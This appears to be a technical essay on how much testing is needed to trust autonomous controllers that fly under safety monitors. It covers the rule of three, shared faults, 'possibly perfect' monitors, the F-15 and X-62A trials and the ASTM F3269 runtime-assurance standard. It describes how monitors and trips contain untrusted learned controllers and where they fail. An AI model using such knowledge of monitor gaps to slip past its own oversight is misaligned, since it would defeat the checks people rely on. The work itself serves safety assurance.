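With a safety net, the vehicle comes to harm only if the controller does something dangerous and the net fails to stop it. If each failure is fairly rare, both together can be very rare, so the team needs far fewer tests than it would for a controller flying alone. In theory, the net can reduce the number of tests by a factor of 100. The reduction is smaller once the team accounts for the tests that the net itself needs and the faults that it shares with the controller.

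### The chance of harm in one trial

Let d be the chance that a trial contains a demand, an occasion on which the controller will cause harm unless the net acts. Let q be the chance that the net then fails, whether because no monitor trips, the abort comes too late or the fallback doesn't work. Some faults defeat the controller and the net together, like the wrong velocity on DART. Let c be the chance that such a fault causes harm during the trial. As long as these chances are small,

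chance of harm = d × q + c

For example, suppose the controller would do harm in one trial in 50, the net fails one time in 20, and a shared fault makes both fail in one trial in 10,000. The chance of harm is then 1 in 1,000 plus 1 in 10,000, or 11 in 10,000. Without the net it would be about 1 in 50.

The formula leaves out the harm that false trips can do, so it suits a vehicle with a safe fallback, such as InnoCube, better than one like NEAR.

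### What a run of clean tests proves

If a program fails a test with probability p, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli start from the same expression in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If p is 1 in 100, the program will pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. So when a program does pass 300 in a row, either it fails less often than 1 in 100, or the team had luck that comes about once in 20 attempts.

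Statisticians express this by saying that p is below 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. For any large n, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n. A table in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 has the same figures. It requires 300 demands without a failure to support a failure rate of 1 in 100, and 30,000 to support 1 in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table in order to criticise it.

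The rule holds only if each test is drawn independently and at random from the situations that will occur in flight, the software stays the same throughout, and there is a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded.

### A target of 1 in 10,000

If a project accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per trial and has no net, d alone has to meet that target. Showing that it does requires about 30,000 clean tests. The Remote Agent team ran ten tests in four weeks on Hotbench, and at that pace 30,000 tests would take roughly 230 years.

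If a net fails on 1 demand in 100, and shared faults are negligible, d can be as high as 1 in 100. The team then needs about 300 clean tests of the controller, which would take 120 weeks on Hotbench. That is still 30 times as many tests as the team ran there, but a well-funded project could do it.

The 230 years are due as much to the slow testbed as to the strict target. On the team's much faster workstations, the planner would have taken only about two minutes per plan, so one workstation could have run 30,000 random planning problems in about six weeks. Butler and Finelli's argument is generally pessimistic, but they recognise this exception. If a program handles only one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to even a very strict requirement may take little more than a year.

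Littlewood and Strigini (2011), however, observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that when a team can run enormous numbers of simulated tests, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. Nobody could read 30,000 plans, so a program would have to check them, and a rule missing from that program would let the same bad plan through every time. The workstations also could not test the timing that caused the Remote Agent's deadlock.

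### Making the net act on purpose

The figure of 1 in 100 for q also needs evidence. By the rule of three, the net must handle about 300 demands in a row to support it. Real demands should be rare, so engineers create them by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults to see whether the system handles them.

A substitute controller that misbehaves on purpose tests the hard limits, monitors and abort together. The Remote Agent team did this for one kind of danger, using a script that used up memory and processor time. Feeding in false sensor readings tests the monitors and everything after them, but not the sensors.

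Lowering the trip level is a safe enough way to test an abort in orbit, because an ordinary manoeuvre then triggers it. InnoCube's operators could have set the rotation limit to 1 degree per second and commanded a normal 120-degree turn. The monitor should have switched LeLaR off soon after the turn began. Repeating this would test, on the real satellite, whether the monitor correctly compares the rotation rate with the limit and switches LeLaR off, but it would not test the gyroscopes at high rates or how the satellite behaves in a fast spin.

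Forced trips are often quick. A full Remote Agent scenario lasted days, whereas a test of the abort command takes minutes. But 300 forced trips count as 300 tests only if they differ in the ways real demands would. On NEAR, a single simulated abort would have exposed the missing command, and repeating it 299 times would have added almost nothing. The team has to vary whatever might affect the abort, such as rotation rate, wheel speed, processor load and when in the control cycle the fault occurs.

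Choosing realistic faults is harder, because engineers would correct any misbehavior they could predict in the controller. Fault injection therefore measures q only for the faults they thought of, and the true value may be higher. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, even the best checker prevented only about half of the mission failures. If q were one half, the example would still require 15,000 controller tests, down from 30,000.

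### The price of combining two bounds

A team with 300 clean controller tests and 300 clean forced trips can't claim 95% confidence that harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000. Each set of tests supports a failure bound of about 1 in 100, with a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, so the chance that at least one bound is wrong may be as high as 10%. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) quotes a short version of this rule: "multiply the claims and add the doubts".

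To be 95% confident of the product of the two failure probabilities, the team can aim for 97.5% confidence in each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes about 3.7, so each part needs roughly 370 tests. The table shows this calculation for three targets, assuming that shared faults are negligible.

| Accepted chance of harm per trial | Clean tests without a net | Clean controller tests plus forced trips with a net |
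|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 37 + 37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 370 + 370 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,700 + 3,700 |

A safety net saves more testing when the target is stricter, because a target 100 times as strict needs only ten times as many tests of each part. A net therefore looks most useful where the requirements are highest, but the assumption about shared faults is also least safe there.

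### Shared faults set a floor

If c is 1 in 1,000, the target of 1 in 10,000 cannot be met. With d and q both at 1 in 100, the total chance of harm is 11 in 10,000. Even a perfect controller and a net that never failed by itself would only reduce it to 10 in 10,000.

Separate tests of the controller and the net cannot show that c is small, because a shared fault appears only when both use the same bad information. The team would have to test them together, and showing that c is below 1 in 10,000 would take another 30,000 tests without a failure, so the net would not have reduced the amount of testing. Those tests would also have to be able to produce the shared fault, which DART's simulator could not do.

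Butler and Finelli prove a similar point about redundant programs. In their example, each of three programs fails about once every 10,000 hours, and two fail together about once every 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. A team that took this as proof that the programs fail independently would calculate a system failure rate of 3 per 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

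Designers sometimes create a shared fault while trying to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby report that the computer controlling the transfer of fuel between tanks could no longer send commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. This rule made an independent monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the rule was there to suppress false alarms, since a working fuel computer could determine the levels more accurately.

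An estimate of c therefore has to come mainly from analysis, such as tracing the source of each of the monitor's inputs. That estimate is a judgement, and it may make up most of the total.

### What the flights add

By the rule of three, the Remote Agent's 300 clean hours of ground system tests support a rate of at most one deadlock in 100 hours. At that rate, the chance of a deadlock within 20 hours is 18%. The program had been running for about that long when the team noticed that the ion engine was still on. The tests therefore made a deadlock that early unlikely but did not rule it out.

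Nayak and colleagues write that the deadlock had not occurred once in "thousands of previous races", which makes the ground record sound stronger. A race is one occasion on which the two threads compete, not a whole test run. Three thousand races without a deadlock would support a deadlock rate of at most 1 in 1,000 per race. If a day in flight contained 500 races, the chance of a deadlock that day could still be as high as 39%. A per-event bound is useful only if the team also knows how many of those events a trial contains.

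By the same arithmetic, the risk of a second deadlock in the six-hour run was roughly 2% to 26%. The lower figure applies if the ground and flight hours were equivalent, since there had been one deadlock in about 320 hours. The higher figure applies if the timing on the spacecraft was different and only the flight hours counted, since there had been one deadlock in 20 hours. The project had no measurements that could show which figure was closer.

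The Remote Agent's net was used for real only once, to stop the deadlocked program, so the flight gives very little evidence about q. At the usual confidence level, one success doesn't rule out even a net that fails on 95% of demands.

LeLaR's safety net was never triggered, so its flights provide no evidence about q. They provide only a little about d. The six clean turns on 17 December 2025, taken alone, are compatible with a d as high as 39%. The controller that Djebko and colleagues flew issued a new command every second, so a 15-minute trial contained up to 900 commands. These can't be counted as 900 separate tests, because each command depends on the state that the previous ones produced, and all of them share the same satellite and starting conditions.

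The longer programmes provide better evidence, because a trial that ends without harm is also evidence against shared faults. EO-1's software had taken more than 3,000 images by July 2005 without damaging the satellite. If each image counts as a trial, this record puts the total chance of harm below about 1 in 1,000 per image. OPS-SAT ran 285 experiments without losing the satellite, which gives a limit of about 1 in 95 per experiment. Both figures are rough, because EO-1's software changed during that period and OPS-SAT's experiments differed greatly. A team with a new, riskier controller could not simply adopt them.

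### Why more testing soon stops helping

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote about software on which lives depend. Their example is a system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A far higher risk is acceptable in an experiment on a research satellite, but the same arithmetic applies if anyone later proposes to use the controller on an airliner.

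Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyses test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the total testing time was about 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 it was about 70 times. Testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures early, so once those are fixed, the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

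Each repair also restarts the count, because it may introduce a fault worse than the one it removes. A team that sees a failure after 299 clean tests and fixes it needs about 300 more clean tests to reach the same bound. Most of the Remote Agent team's ground runs tested versions that never flew, and the team had picked many cases because they looked difficult. Difficult cases are good for finding bugs, but the pass rate on them doesn't measure how often the software would fail in flight.

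Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask directly how likely a system is to keep working. Somebody who knows nothing else about a system, and sees it run for a time t without failure, should give it an even chance of running for another t. The chance that it survives a further time s is

t/(t + s)

By this estimate, after 300 hours of testing without a deadlock, the Remote Agent had an 86% chance of running for two days without one. Those odds were good enough for an experiment that controllers could stop, but would have been poor for a program that had to keep the spacecraft working.

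A claim that goes much further than the tests support has to rest on strong beliefs from other sources. The success of earlier projects supports such a claim less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who knew only that the Remote Agent, EO-1 and LeLaR experiments had left their spacecraft unharmed would therefore give a fourth trial an 80% chance of doing the same. Engineers know far more about each design, and most of their confidence has to rest on that knowledge.

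### A monitor that may be perfect

A short, simple monitor may justify stronger confidence because it might contain no faults at all. If so, it will never fail, however often it has to intervene. Littlewood and Rushby calculate how much confidence such a "possibly perfect" safeguard adds.

Their idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two systems could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler.

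Let p_A be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand. Let p_B be the chance that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. For the reactor to stay on when it should shut down, the complex system has to fail and the simple one has to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. The chance that both fail on a demand is therefore at most

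p_A × p_B

Knight and Leveson's experiment found that programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. The correct formula for two fallible programs has an extra term for this overlap, and engineers rarely know its size. Multiplying is valid here because whether a program is perfect does not depend on the input. If p_B is known, a failure of the complex system on one input therefore gives no reason to change p_B.

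For a controller under a monitor, which is closer to an autonomous experiment, Littlewood and Rushby derive the bound

M + F × P

F is the rate at which the controller breaks a safety rule, P is the chance that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of harm from anything the two share, such as a sensor. F × P + M resembles d × q + c, but P and q are different quantities. Three hundred clean forced trips can show that a monitor probably fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100, but not that it never fails. Confidence that the monitor is perfect has to come mainly from analysing the design and, ideally, proving that the code meets its specification. With that confidence, the team no longer has to guess which demands will arise, because a perfect monitor handles all of them.

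Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software. For a two-part system like Sizewell's, they take a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the complex part, a 1 in 100 chance that the simple part is imperfect, and 1 in 100,000 for common causes. Multiplying the first two figures and adding the third gives about 2 in 100,000, half of it from common causes. They base the common-cause figure on a limit that British nuclear assessors put on such claims, however good the evidence looks.

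The result depends on demanding assumptions. If the finished monitor fails a single test, the team can no longer claim that it is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say the team must then replace it rather than patch it. Assessors also don't know F and P exactly, and one discovery can change their view of both. If the controller fails a test because the team misunderstood a requirement, assessors should consider whether the monitor's specification contains the same misunderstanding. The allowance for common causes has to cover this doubt too.

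Even a monitor that follows its rule perfectly is also of little use if the rule is wrong. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were struggling to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. A monitor had treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as evidence of a faulty data connection and had reset it, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified.

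InnoCube's rotation monitor is a fairly good candidate for a possibly perfect safeguard, because it only has to compare three rates with fixed limits. This claim would be much harder to make for EO-1's planner or executive, which have large models of the spacecraft. But InnoCube's monitor and LeLaR both relied on gyroscopes, and during the trials the team calculated the satellite's attitude from gyroscope readings alone, without the Sun sensors. Every gyroscope fault that hides a spin therefore belongs in M, and proving the monitor's code correct would not reduce M.

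### The charge of false precision

Daniels and Tudor reject most of this arithmetic. They argue that software does not wear out and that its chance of success varies from run to run. A program that adds 1 to a 16-bit counter on every run may work 65,535 times and fail on the next. One that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run without error for 35,040 hours, and fail on 29 February 2020. They quote the aviation software guidance DO-178C, which says that the methods then available for predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". They recommend better requirements and mathematical proof instead. Tudor's company sells a proof tool, which they promote in the paper.

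Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples do not meet the conditions of the statistical method. That is a fair answer to the leap-year case, because running a clock forward from 1 March is not random testing. A tester who chose dates at random from a four-year cycle would have a 95% chance of hitting 29 February within about 4,400 tests. The reply is less reassuring in practice, since somebody has to realise that the date matters before varying it in the tests.

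Short trials avoid some of the difficulty. A counter that goes up once a second and has a maximum of 65,535 takes more than 18 hours to overflow, so it cannot do so in a 15-minute trial that begins with a restart. If the same program ran a satellite full-time, the counter would overflow on the first day. Short trials without failures are therefore poor evidence that a program is safe for permanent operation, even if they add up to many hours.

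Daniels and Tudor also accept, as an exception, that the statistical assumption may hold for a software interlock that follows simple logic and keeps no data between runs. A monitor that compares one reading with one limit nearly fits that description, but a planner that keeps its schedule and its model of the spacecraft from hour to hour does not. Their criticism therefore weakens a figure for d much more than a figure for q.

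Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that refusing to use numbers does not remove the uncertainty. People who prefer proof to testing, or the reverse, are still claiming that their choice leads to fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues more modestly that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so is unlikely to be practical in every case.

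For an autonomous experiment, the objection is strongest against c. A project that reports a total risk of 1.1 in 1,000 has usually measured only the 0.1 and estimated the rest, so presenting the sum as a measurement would be misleading. A rough estimate can still help the team decide what to do next. With d and q at 1 in 100 and c at 1 in 1,000, halving d takes about 300 more clean controller tests and lowers the risk from 11 to 10.5 in 10,000. Halving c, perhaps by giving the monitor its own sensor, lowers the risk to 6 in 10,000. The sensor would still be the better choice if the true value of c were only a fifth of the estimate.

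## Aircraft trials and standards that give credit for a monitor

Unlike InnoCube, an aircraft cannot idle after an abort, so something must take control at once. On a crewed test aircraft, the last fallback is a pilot. Pilots can deal with faults that designers did not foresee, but they need time to notice and react.

If an experimental controller fails while the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, a pilot who takes two seconds to respond loses 250 metres of height before the recovery begins. That is more than the roughly 210 metres the aircraft then loses while pulling out at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.

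*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that manoeuvres with large g-forces can disorient pilots or make them unconscious. A controller that manoeuvres too hard could therefore cause an emergency and incapacitate the pilot who is supposed to end it. This is one reason to put an automatic monitor between the controller and the pilot.

### A 6 g limit that allowed 10.5 g

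NASA used a heavily modified F-15 to test neural networks that could help pilots control a damaged aircraft. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, the network learned during flights in 2006 while the flight control system simulated failures. The network ran on a research computer with no backup and sent corrections to four redundant flight control computers.

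Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the main danger as a hardover, an erroneous command that rapidly moves a control surface a long way and holds it there. The pilot also required that disengaging the network not change the aircraft's acceleration by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

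The first monitor compared the aircraft's state with a set of limits that the pilot selected on a cockpit display. If any value exceeded its limits, the flight computers returned to the conventional control laws and alerted the control room. When engineers tested a nose-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, but the aircraft still reached about 10.5 g because of its momentum. In a similar test of the roll controls, the monitor never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit. The team considered both responses unacceptable.

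Lowering the 6 g limit would probably not have been enough. Steady level flight is 1 g, so the pilot's condition allowed a peak of 3 g, and the aircraft had overshot the trip level by 4.5 g. An earlier trip would have reduced the overshoot, but even if the overshoot had halved to 2.25 g, the limit would have had to be 0.75 g, which would have tripped the monitor in level flight.

The engineers instead added a "floating limiter", which restricted the network's correction signals before they could move the aircraft too far. It held the same hardover to about 2.3 g. If this is the total load, as the 10.5 g apparently was, the load changed by 1.3 g from level flight, well within the pilot's condition.

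NASA also held the network to a lower software standard than the code that limited it. Bosworth's slides on the project list the learning algorithm as Class B software and the flight control laws as the stricter Class A. The limiter was in the flight control computers, so the network had only limited authority over the aircraft even if its software contained a mistake.

### From design review to flight in four months

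NASA's F/A-18 testbed shows how much time this arrangement can save. Miller's *Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Baseline Control Law* describes an experimental control law that uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate how to move the control surfaces. It did not learn, but the team intended it as a base for adaptive controllers.

The research computers exchanged data with the standard flight computers in three modes: disengaged, armed and engaged. The experiment controlled the aircraft only when engaged, so engineers could first see what it would do. The system limited the speeds and altitudes at which an experiment could stay engaged, and the pilot could restore the standard control laws at any time with the autopilot disengage switch.

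The team held its preliminary design review on 18 May 2010 and flew the control law on 27 September, after less than a month of formal software testing. A revised version flew 25 days later. Miller attributes this pace to the research computers' design and to a robust aircraft flying within a restricted range. Three pilots flew the control law for about five hours in total, which Miller says was far too little to explore it fully.

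Separating an experiment from the standard computers can make the experimental controller slightly worse by delaying its commands. Here, commands from the more capable research computer reached the pitch and roll controls 0.0125 seconds later than commands from the other one. At one cycle per second, that delay reduces the phase margin, a measure of how much extra delay a control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable, by 4.5 degrees. The pitch controls had less phase margin than the team wanted at most flight conditions, and Miller names the added delay as a main cause.

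### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that AI agents controlled it on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. By September 2023, agents were flying mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

The school kept the aircraft's existing "safety trips" for these flights. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, they date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experiment, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot, who therefore does not have to make the first correction. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. A pilot therefore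 has to resist interfering too soon.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller set of safety layers for a proposed trial called Have Leash. A neural network would bring one aircraft into formation with another, and a filter would change commands that risked a collision or took the aircraft out of its permitted area. Safety trips would confine the experiment to a small part of the F-16's normal operating range. If the aircraft left that range, the trips would turn off both the network and the filter, so this older safety net would also guard against mistakes in the newer filter. A safety pilot could take over at any time. Early tests could use a simulated lead aircraft, so that the two could not collide.

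The agents' software changed quickly between flights, with Edwards Air Force Base reporting more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Few of those flights can have tested the same version, so their combined record provides little evidence about any one version. The safety trips did not change, so evidence about them can accumulate across flights, whichever agent causes a trip.

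Gray says that all of these tests counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. The 21 flights alone could not show that, because even if none of them had caused any harm, they would show only that the chance of harm was below about 13% per flight. The evidence for the claim has to come mainly from the design of the safety trips and their earlier record.

Whether a safety pilot can correct a mistake in time also depends on the manoeuvre. In the nose-to-nose dogfights, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they had been on a collision course, they would have met in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly have noticed and corrected a mistake in that time, so the separation rules had to prevent such a course much earlier.

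The X-62A flew learned agents again in autumn 2025, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin and students at the school trained agents in simulation to evade missiles, then tested at least five of them in about six flights. The crew took off manually and chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet. They took back control when the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit by it or exceeded safety parameters.

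To turn left on one run, the agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally bank left and pull back. A safety pilot may have only seconds to decide whether an unfamiliar manoeuvre is dangerous, which makes a learned agent harder to supervise than a conventional autopilot whose behaviour the pilot knows.

More flights are likely. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes plans to give the aircraft a new radar and reports that test pilots remain aboard to disengage the agent. Public accounts of the AI flights do not include counts of safety trips or pilot takeovers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents usually stayed within the limits on their own.

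### Pilots who tried to break the limits

The most detailed published results from an X-62A safety system come from flights in which a human acted as the untrusted controller. Singletary and colleagues tested a filter called Guardrails on five flights with 14 test points between 9 and 20 September 2024. Pilots tried to exceed the limits it enforced, which is a form of fault injection.

Guardrails blends the pilot's command with that of a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. It repeatedly predicts how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it started that turn now. The smallest predicted margin, h, determines the share λ of the command that comes from the fallback:

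λ = e^(−βh)

At zero margin λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. The constant β determines how early the filter intervenes. If engineers choose it so that λ is one half at a margin of 500 feet, the fallback's share is a quarter at 1,000 feet and about 6% at 2,000 feet. A higher β would make the filter intervene later, but control would then shift more abruptly near the limit.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. But the filter began to act well before the aircraft reached the floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit. In other tests, the pilot repeatedly tried to turn into forbidden airspace, and the filter prevented it.

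The load limits worked less precisely. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and the angle of its wings to the airflow.

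This is good evidence that a filter can work on a fast aircraft without taking control away completely, but it is not enough to show high reliability. Even if each test point counts as an independent trial, fourteen successes support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 19%. Singletary also heads a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

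The F-15 team's two software classes were an early form of the trade-off behind runtime assurance standards, which accept less assurance for a complex function if a trusted monitor keeps its behaviour within safe limits. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published as F3269 by the international standards organisation ASTM, sets out this trade-off in general terms.

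Aviation developers normally have to show that they built and tested each piece of software with a rigour that matches the harm its failure could cause. F3269 waives this requirement for what it calls a complex function, such as a neural network or a commercial program whose source code is unavailable, if a monitor, a switch and a fallback keep the aircraft safe when the function misbehaves. Developers must then build those three parts, and the program that checks their input data, to the required level of rigour.

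Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* how to choose the level of assurance for the parts that guard a complex function. If a failure of that function would have required the highest level, the parts that guard it need the highest level too. The rigour therefore moves from the controller to the safety net, in the hope that the net is simple enough for conventional methods to work.

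The 2021 edition separates the outer bound, which the aircraft must not cross, from a lower trigger level at which the fallback takes over. If the aircraft crosses the outer bound, the whole arrangement has failed. Even the small overshoots in the Guardrails tests would have been failures if 4 g had been the outer bound, but they could have been acceptable if 4 g had been the trigger and the outer bound somewhat higher.

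F3269 also requires developers to work out where the safety net is effective. If D_M is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_F the set in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, the complex function may operate only in

D_M ∩ D_F

For example, if the monitors work from 200 to 450 knots and the fallback from 250 to 500, the experiment may fly only between 250 and 450 knots. Outside that range, developers have to add a monitor or fallback, or forbid the operation.

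Several other requirements address problems that occurred in earlier projects, although the spacecraft flew before the standard existed.

| Requirement in the 2021 edition | Earlier problem |
|---|---|
| Account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery | The F-15 tripped at 6 g and reached 10.5 g |
| Check data before the monitor and fallback use it | DART's collision avoidance used a wrong velocity |
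| Ensure that the fallback keeps the vehicle within its bounds | Hitomi's safe mode made it spin faster |
| Detect and handle failures of the safety net's own parts | Clementine's watchdog froze with its computer |

The standard was written mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but it says parts of it may suit crewed ones. It allows a human to serve as the complex function or the fallback. It recommends, but does not require, setting an acceptable rate of false alarms, and it leaves the number to the developer. It also advises against rapid switching back and forth, and against using a safety net to make up for a poorly designed controller.

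### How far regulators have gone

ASTM hoped that applicants would use the first edition of its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) to show that they met the rules, but a standard from an industry body does not oblige a regulator to approve an aircraft. In the second edition (2021), which it still listed as active in 2026, ASTM acknowledged that no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions.

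One of Nagarajan's co-authors, a software specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), contributed an example of a machine-learning autopilot. In it, a conventional fallback would take over if the autopilot tried an unsafe manoeuvre, and the pilot would be a second fallback. This shows interest in the method, but an example in a standard is not FAA approval. Nagarajan's paper says aviation authorities still required the traditional route, with evidence for each component.

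European rules made it easier to get credit for a monitor on some uncrewed aircraft, because the requirements depend on the risk of each flight. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that would fly only over thinly populated land, with a monitor that would end the flight if the drone left its permitted area. The monitor only had to keep the drone from coming down on a town, regardless of how well the autopilot worked. This credit is much easier to justify than credit for a learned controller on an airliner, where ending the flight is not an option.

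### The case for certifying the guard

The supporters' strongest argument is that verifying an autonomous controller directly is impossible. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 11,000 years to complete a hundred billion hours. Proofs for neural networks can't yet replace that testing, so a rule that required direct evidence would in practice forbid these controllers.

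An appendix to F3269 treats the human pilot as a complex function that aviation already relies on but nobody can verify. A licence is evidence of competence, but a licensed pilot can still black out. The US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that predicts collisions with the ground, takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The system responds to the aircraft's path, so it does not need to predict why the pilot will fail.

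Runtime assurance could also make improvements easier to approve. Under F3269, a developer could replace the complex function after certification with little change to the evidence for the rest of the system. Without runtime assurance, a small correction to a neural network might require repeating most of the original testing. Hobbs and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation argue that many valuable autonomous missions will remain too risky until runtime assurance matures.

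### Who specifies the monitor, and how often it trips

Critics can reply that the method moves the hardest part into the monitor's requirements. Someone has to identify every way the controller could endanger the aircraft and set a measurable limit for each. The F-15's first monitor followed its rule in the roll test and allowed an unacceptable response. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits while its speed dropped. Building either monitor to the highest level of assurance would not have added the missing limit.

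For some tasks, a simple monitor may not exist. A monitor can check an altitude limit with an altimeter and a number, but if a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, a monitor can check its answer only with another way of finding the runway. If that other method is reliable enough to certify, the network may be unnecessary. Supporters of monitors can answer that the monitor needs only to detect serious disagreement between the two methods and send the aircraft around for another attempt. This works as long as the aircraft has enough fuel and another attempt is safer than continuing the landing.

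Frequent trips also mean that passengers or operators often get the fallback's performance instead of the controller's. If a controller flies for 20 minutes on average before a trip and the fallback then flies for ten, the fallback is in control a third of the time. Engineers can widen the limits to reduce trips, but they then lose some of the margin that justified the credit. The agents that Hobbs and colleagues trained with a safety filter similarly came to depend on it.

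Trips also add risk, because each real demand is another chance for the net to fail. Suppose it fails on one demand in a million. If the controller causes a demand every 1,000 hours, harm occurs about once in a billion hours. If the controller causes ten demands an hour, harm occurs about once in 100,000 hours with the same net. Certification credit should therefore depend on a measured limit on the demand rate, as well as on the quality of the monitor and fallback. F3269's advice against poor controllers is consistent with this, but the standard sets no numerical limit.

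The supporters are more convincing about trials, where a team can restrict the flight conditions, put a pilot aboard and stop after a few hours. The critics' objections are more serious for routine operation, where the controller meets more varied conditions and there may be no trained test pilot to take over when the monitor trips. Data on how often the monitors trip, and whether those trips were correct, could settle part of the disagreement.

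An earlier X-62A project, the 2015 Have Raider trial, collected data of this kind. A conventional controller flew the aircraft into formation while an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have intervened. The safety pilot remained responsible for avoiding a collision. Such recordings can reveal false trips without ending any runs, but the team still has to test the recovery manoeuvre separately.
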